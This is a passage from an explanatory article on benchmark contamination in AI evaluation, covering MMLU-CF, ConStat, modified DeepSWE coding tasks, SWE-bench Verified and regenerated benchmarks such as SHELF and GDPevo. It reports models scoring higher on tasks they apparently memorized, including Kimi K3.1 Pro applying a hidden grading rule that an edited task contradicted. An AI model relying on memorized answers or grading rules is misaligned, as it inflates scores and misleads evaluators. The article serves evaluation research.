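Memorized wording therefore seems to have raised MMLU scores by 1 to 2 points. The true effect could be larger, because models had probably seen some of the web questions too, and because having seen a question can help a model even after someone rewords it.

Zhao and colleagues also found direct evidence that some models had seen MMLU. They gave 40 models 1,000 MMLU questions without the options, and about four wrote out the original options for between 1% and 5% of the questions. On MMLU-CF, no model did so for more than 0.2%. Part of that difference must come from the rewriting, because a model that remembered the original web page would write options that no longer match those in MMLU-CF.

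Applying ConStat's logic to the first table shows which drops are suspicious. The five models closest to Qwen2 72B on MMLU-CF average 77.4% on MMLU, so its 82.3% is about 5 points higher than expected, much less than its full drop of 18.6 points. Even those 5 points are uncertain, because changing the prompt alone can move MMLU scores by about that much, and the MMLU column mixes results from different sources. For seven of the 50 models, it gives scores on MMLU-Redux, Gema and colleagues' corrected version of MMLU, which is a different test.

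The name "contamination-free" is also an overstatement. Every question in MMLU-CF is a rewrite of one on a public web page, where crawlers can find the original and its answer. The two versions are semantic duplicates, so training on the original can raise a model's score even if the model doesn't recall it word for word.

### Modified coding tasks

By 2026, researchers were applying the same idea to coding agents. DeepSWE, a benchmark from Datacurve, has 113 programming tasks set in 91 open-source projects, according to Epoch AI. Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted them to the projects, to keep them out of the public code that models train on. In October 2026, Gavin Lo and Justin Lo released MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 of these tasks, for example by requiring lowercase filenames. They updated the reference solutions and tests to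 match.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a repeat of the comparison on two models, with the same software running both versions.

| | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Kimi-K3.1-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 89 original tasks | 75.8% | 83.8% |
| 89 modified tasks | 62.5% | 68.0% |
| Drop (points) | 13.3 | 15.8 |

Each model had four attempts at every original task and two at every modified one. The drops are too large to be chance, but the difference between them could be. Qin and colleagues suggest the models may have overfitted to the benchmark. The changes to the tasks are small, which supports their view, but an extra requirement also gives an agent one more way to fail.

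Similar losses in two models don't show which of these explanations is right. A model released before DeepSWE would make a good reference, since it can't have trained on the published tasks. If it also lost about 13 points, the modified tasks would be harder. If it lost only 3, the newer models' scores on the original tasks would look inflated.

How a model fails can be more informative than how often it fails. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker (2026) edited a task file to contradict one of the hidden grading rules that Kimi K3.1 Pro sometimes states, and the model kept applying the old rule. Greater difficulty could explain a lower score on an edited task, but not why the model followed a rule that the task contradicted.

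Multiple-choice items with a changed detail, such as the one-buyer version of the monopoly question, allow a similar check. A model can also give the old answer because it overlooked the change, so the researcher would have to compare how often it and other models give that answer.

### Why a new test may not stay new

The comparison is less reliable if the generator reproduces questions from the old test. When GPT-4-Turbo is given a few GSM8K problems and asked for more, it may write problems it memorized from GSM8K's test set. A contaminated model would then do well on both tests, and ConStat would underestimate how much contamination inflated its score. Writing the questions after a model's training ended doesn't prevent this, because a new question can paraphrase one published before then.

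Methods such as Benchmark Self-Evolving deliberately keep part of the original question. A model that has memorized the solution to the Janet's ducks problem has an advantage on most variants of it. High scores on variants are therefore weaker evidence that a model is uncontaminated than high scores on unrelated questions that test the same skill.

New tests can leak after publication. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of software engineering tasks, in August 2024, and developers soon reported scores on it for most leading models. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) described the benchmark as "increasingly contaminated", reported flaws in its tests, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

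### Regenerating the test again and again

One response is to write new tests faster than the old ones leak. SHELF, Bommarito's library-classification benchmark, is both a dataset and the program that generates it. The program generated all 62,899 documents in or after November 2025, later than any of the embedding models in the main comparison, so none of those models can have trained on them. Once future models have trained on the public release, the program can generate another set with the same labels and task design.

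Bommarito claims only what timing can establish, which is that there is no direct overlap. Model-written text still differs from human text. For example, search systems tend to rank model-written passages above equivalent human ones. The claim also doesn't cover the newer language models that Bommarito tested on one of the tasks.

Generation can even create leaks between the training and test sets of a new dataset. In a pilot for SHELF, eight models each wrote a document for every one of 600 briefs. Splitting the documents individually into training and test sets left 598 of the 600 briefs with documents in both. The newer part of SHELF keeps all documents from the same brief in one set, but this isn't guaranteed for the 42,532 older documents.

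*GDPevo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an agent learns from five practice tasks before it attempts five test tasks in the same simulated business. Success depends on company-specific rules, such as when invoices expire, that a model can't know from general training. Each practice task involves some of the rules, and the test tasks combine them in new ways.

Agents running GPT-5.5 build almost everything, from the business's software to the grading programs. People only collect the public benchmarks that serve as starting points. The first release had 120 tasks, and the pipeline produced another 120 in under two days. Zhou and colleagues present the pipeline as a practical response to contamination because it can replace tasks soon after they leak.

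However, the second release covers healthcare, law and data work, while the first covers customer management, business administration and finance. Because the subjects differ, the second isn't a replacement for the first, and comparing a model's scores on the two wouldn't show whether the first had leaked. Zhou and colleagues pool both releases in their experiments.

The quality checks would help produce a matched replacement. A group of test tasks passes only if a calibration agent scores roughly 40% to 60% on it without practice, gains about 10 to 30 points from practice, and still finishes below 80%. At least five of six reviewer agents must then approve the group. These limits keep difficulty similar across releases only if the calibration agent stays the same. With a stronger agent, the same limits would produce harder tasks, and scores from different releases would no longer be comparable.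 The reviewers all run on the same model, so they may miss the same faults.

Frequent replacement also requires testing every model again on each new version. Zhao and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer a single private test to LiveBench, a benchmark that regularly adds questions from recent sources. Older models are a particular problem because a company may have withdrawn them before the new version appears, so their old scores can't be compared with the new ones.
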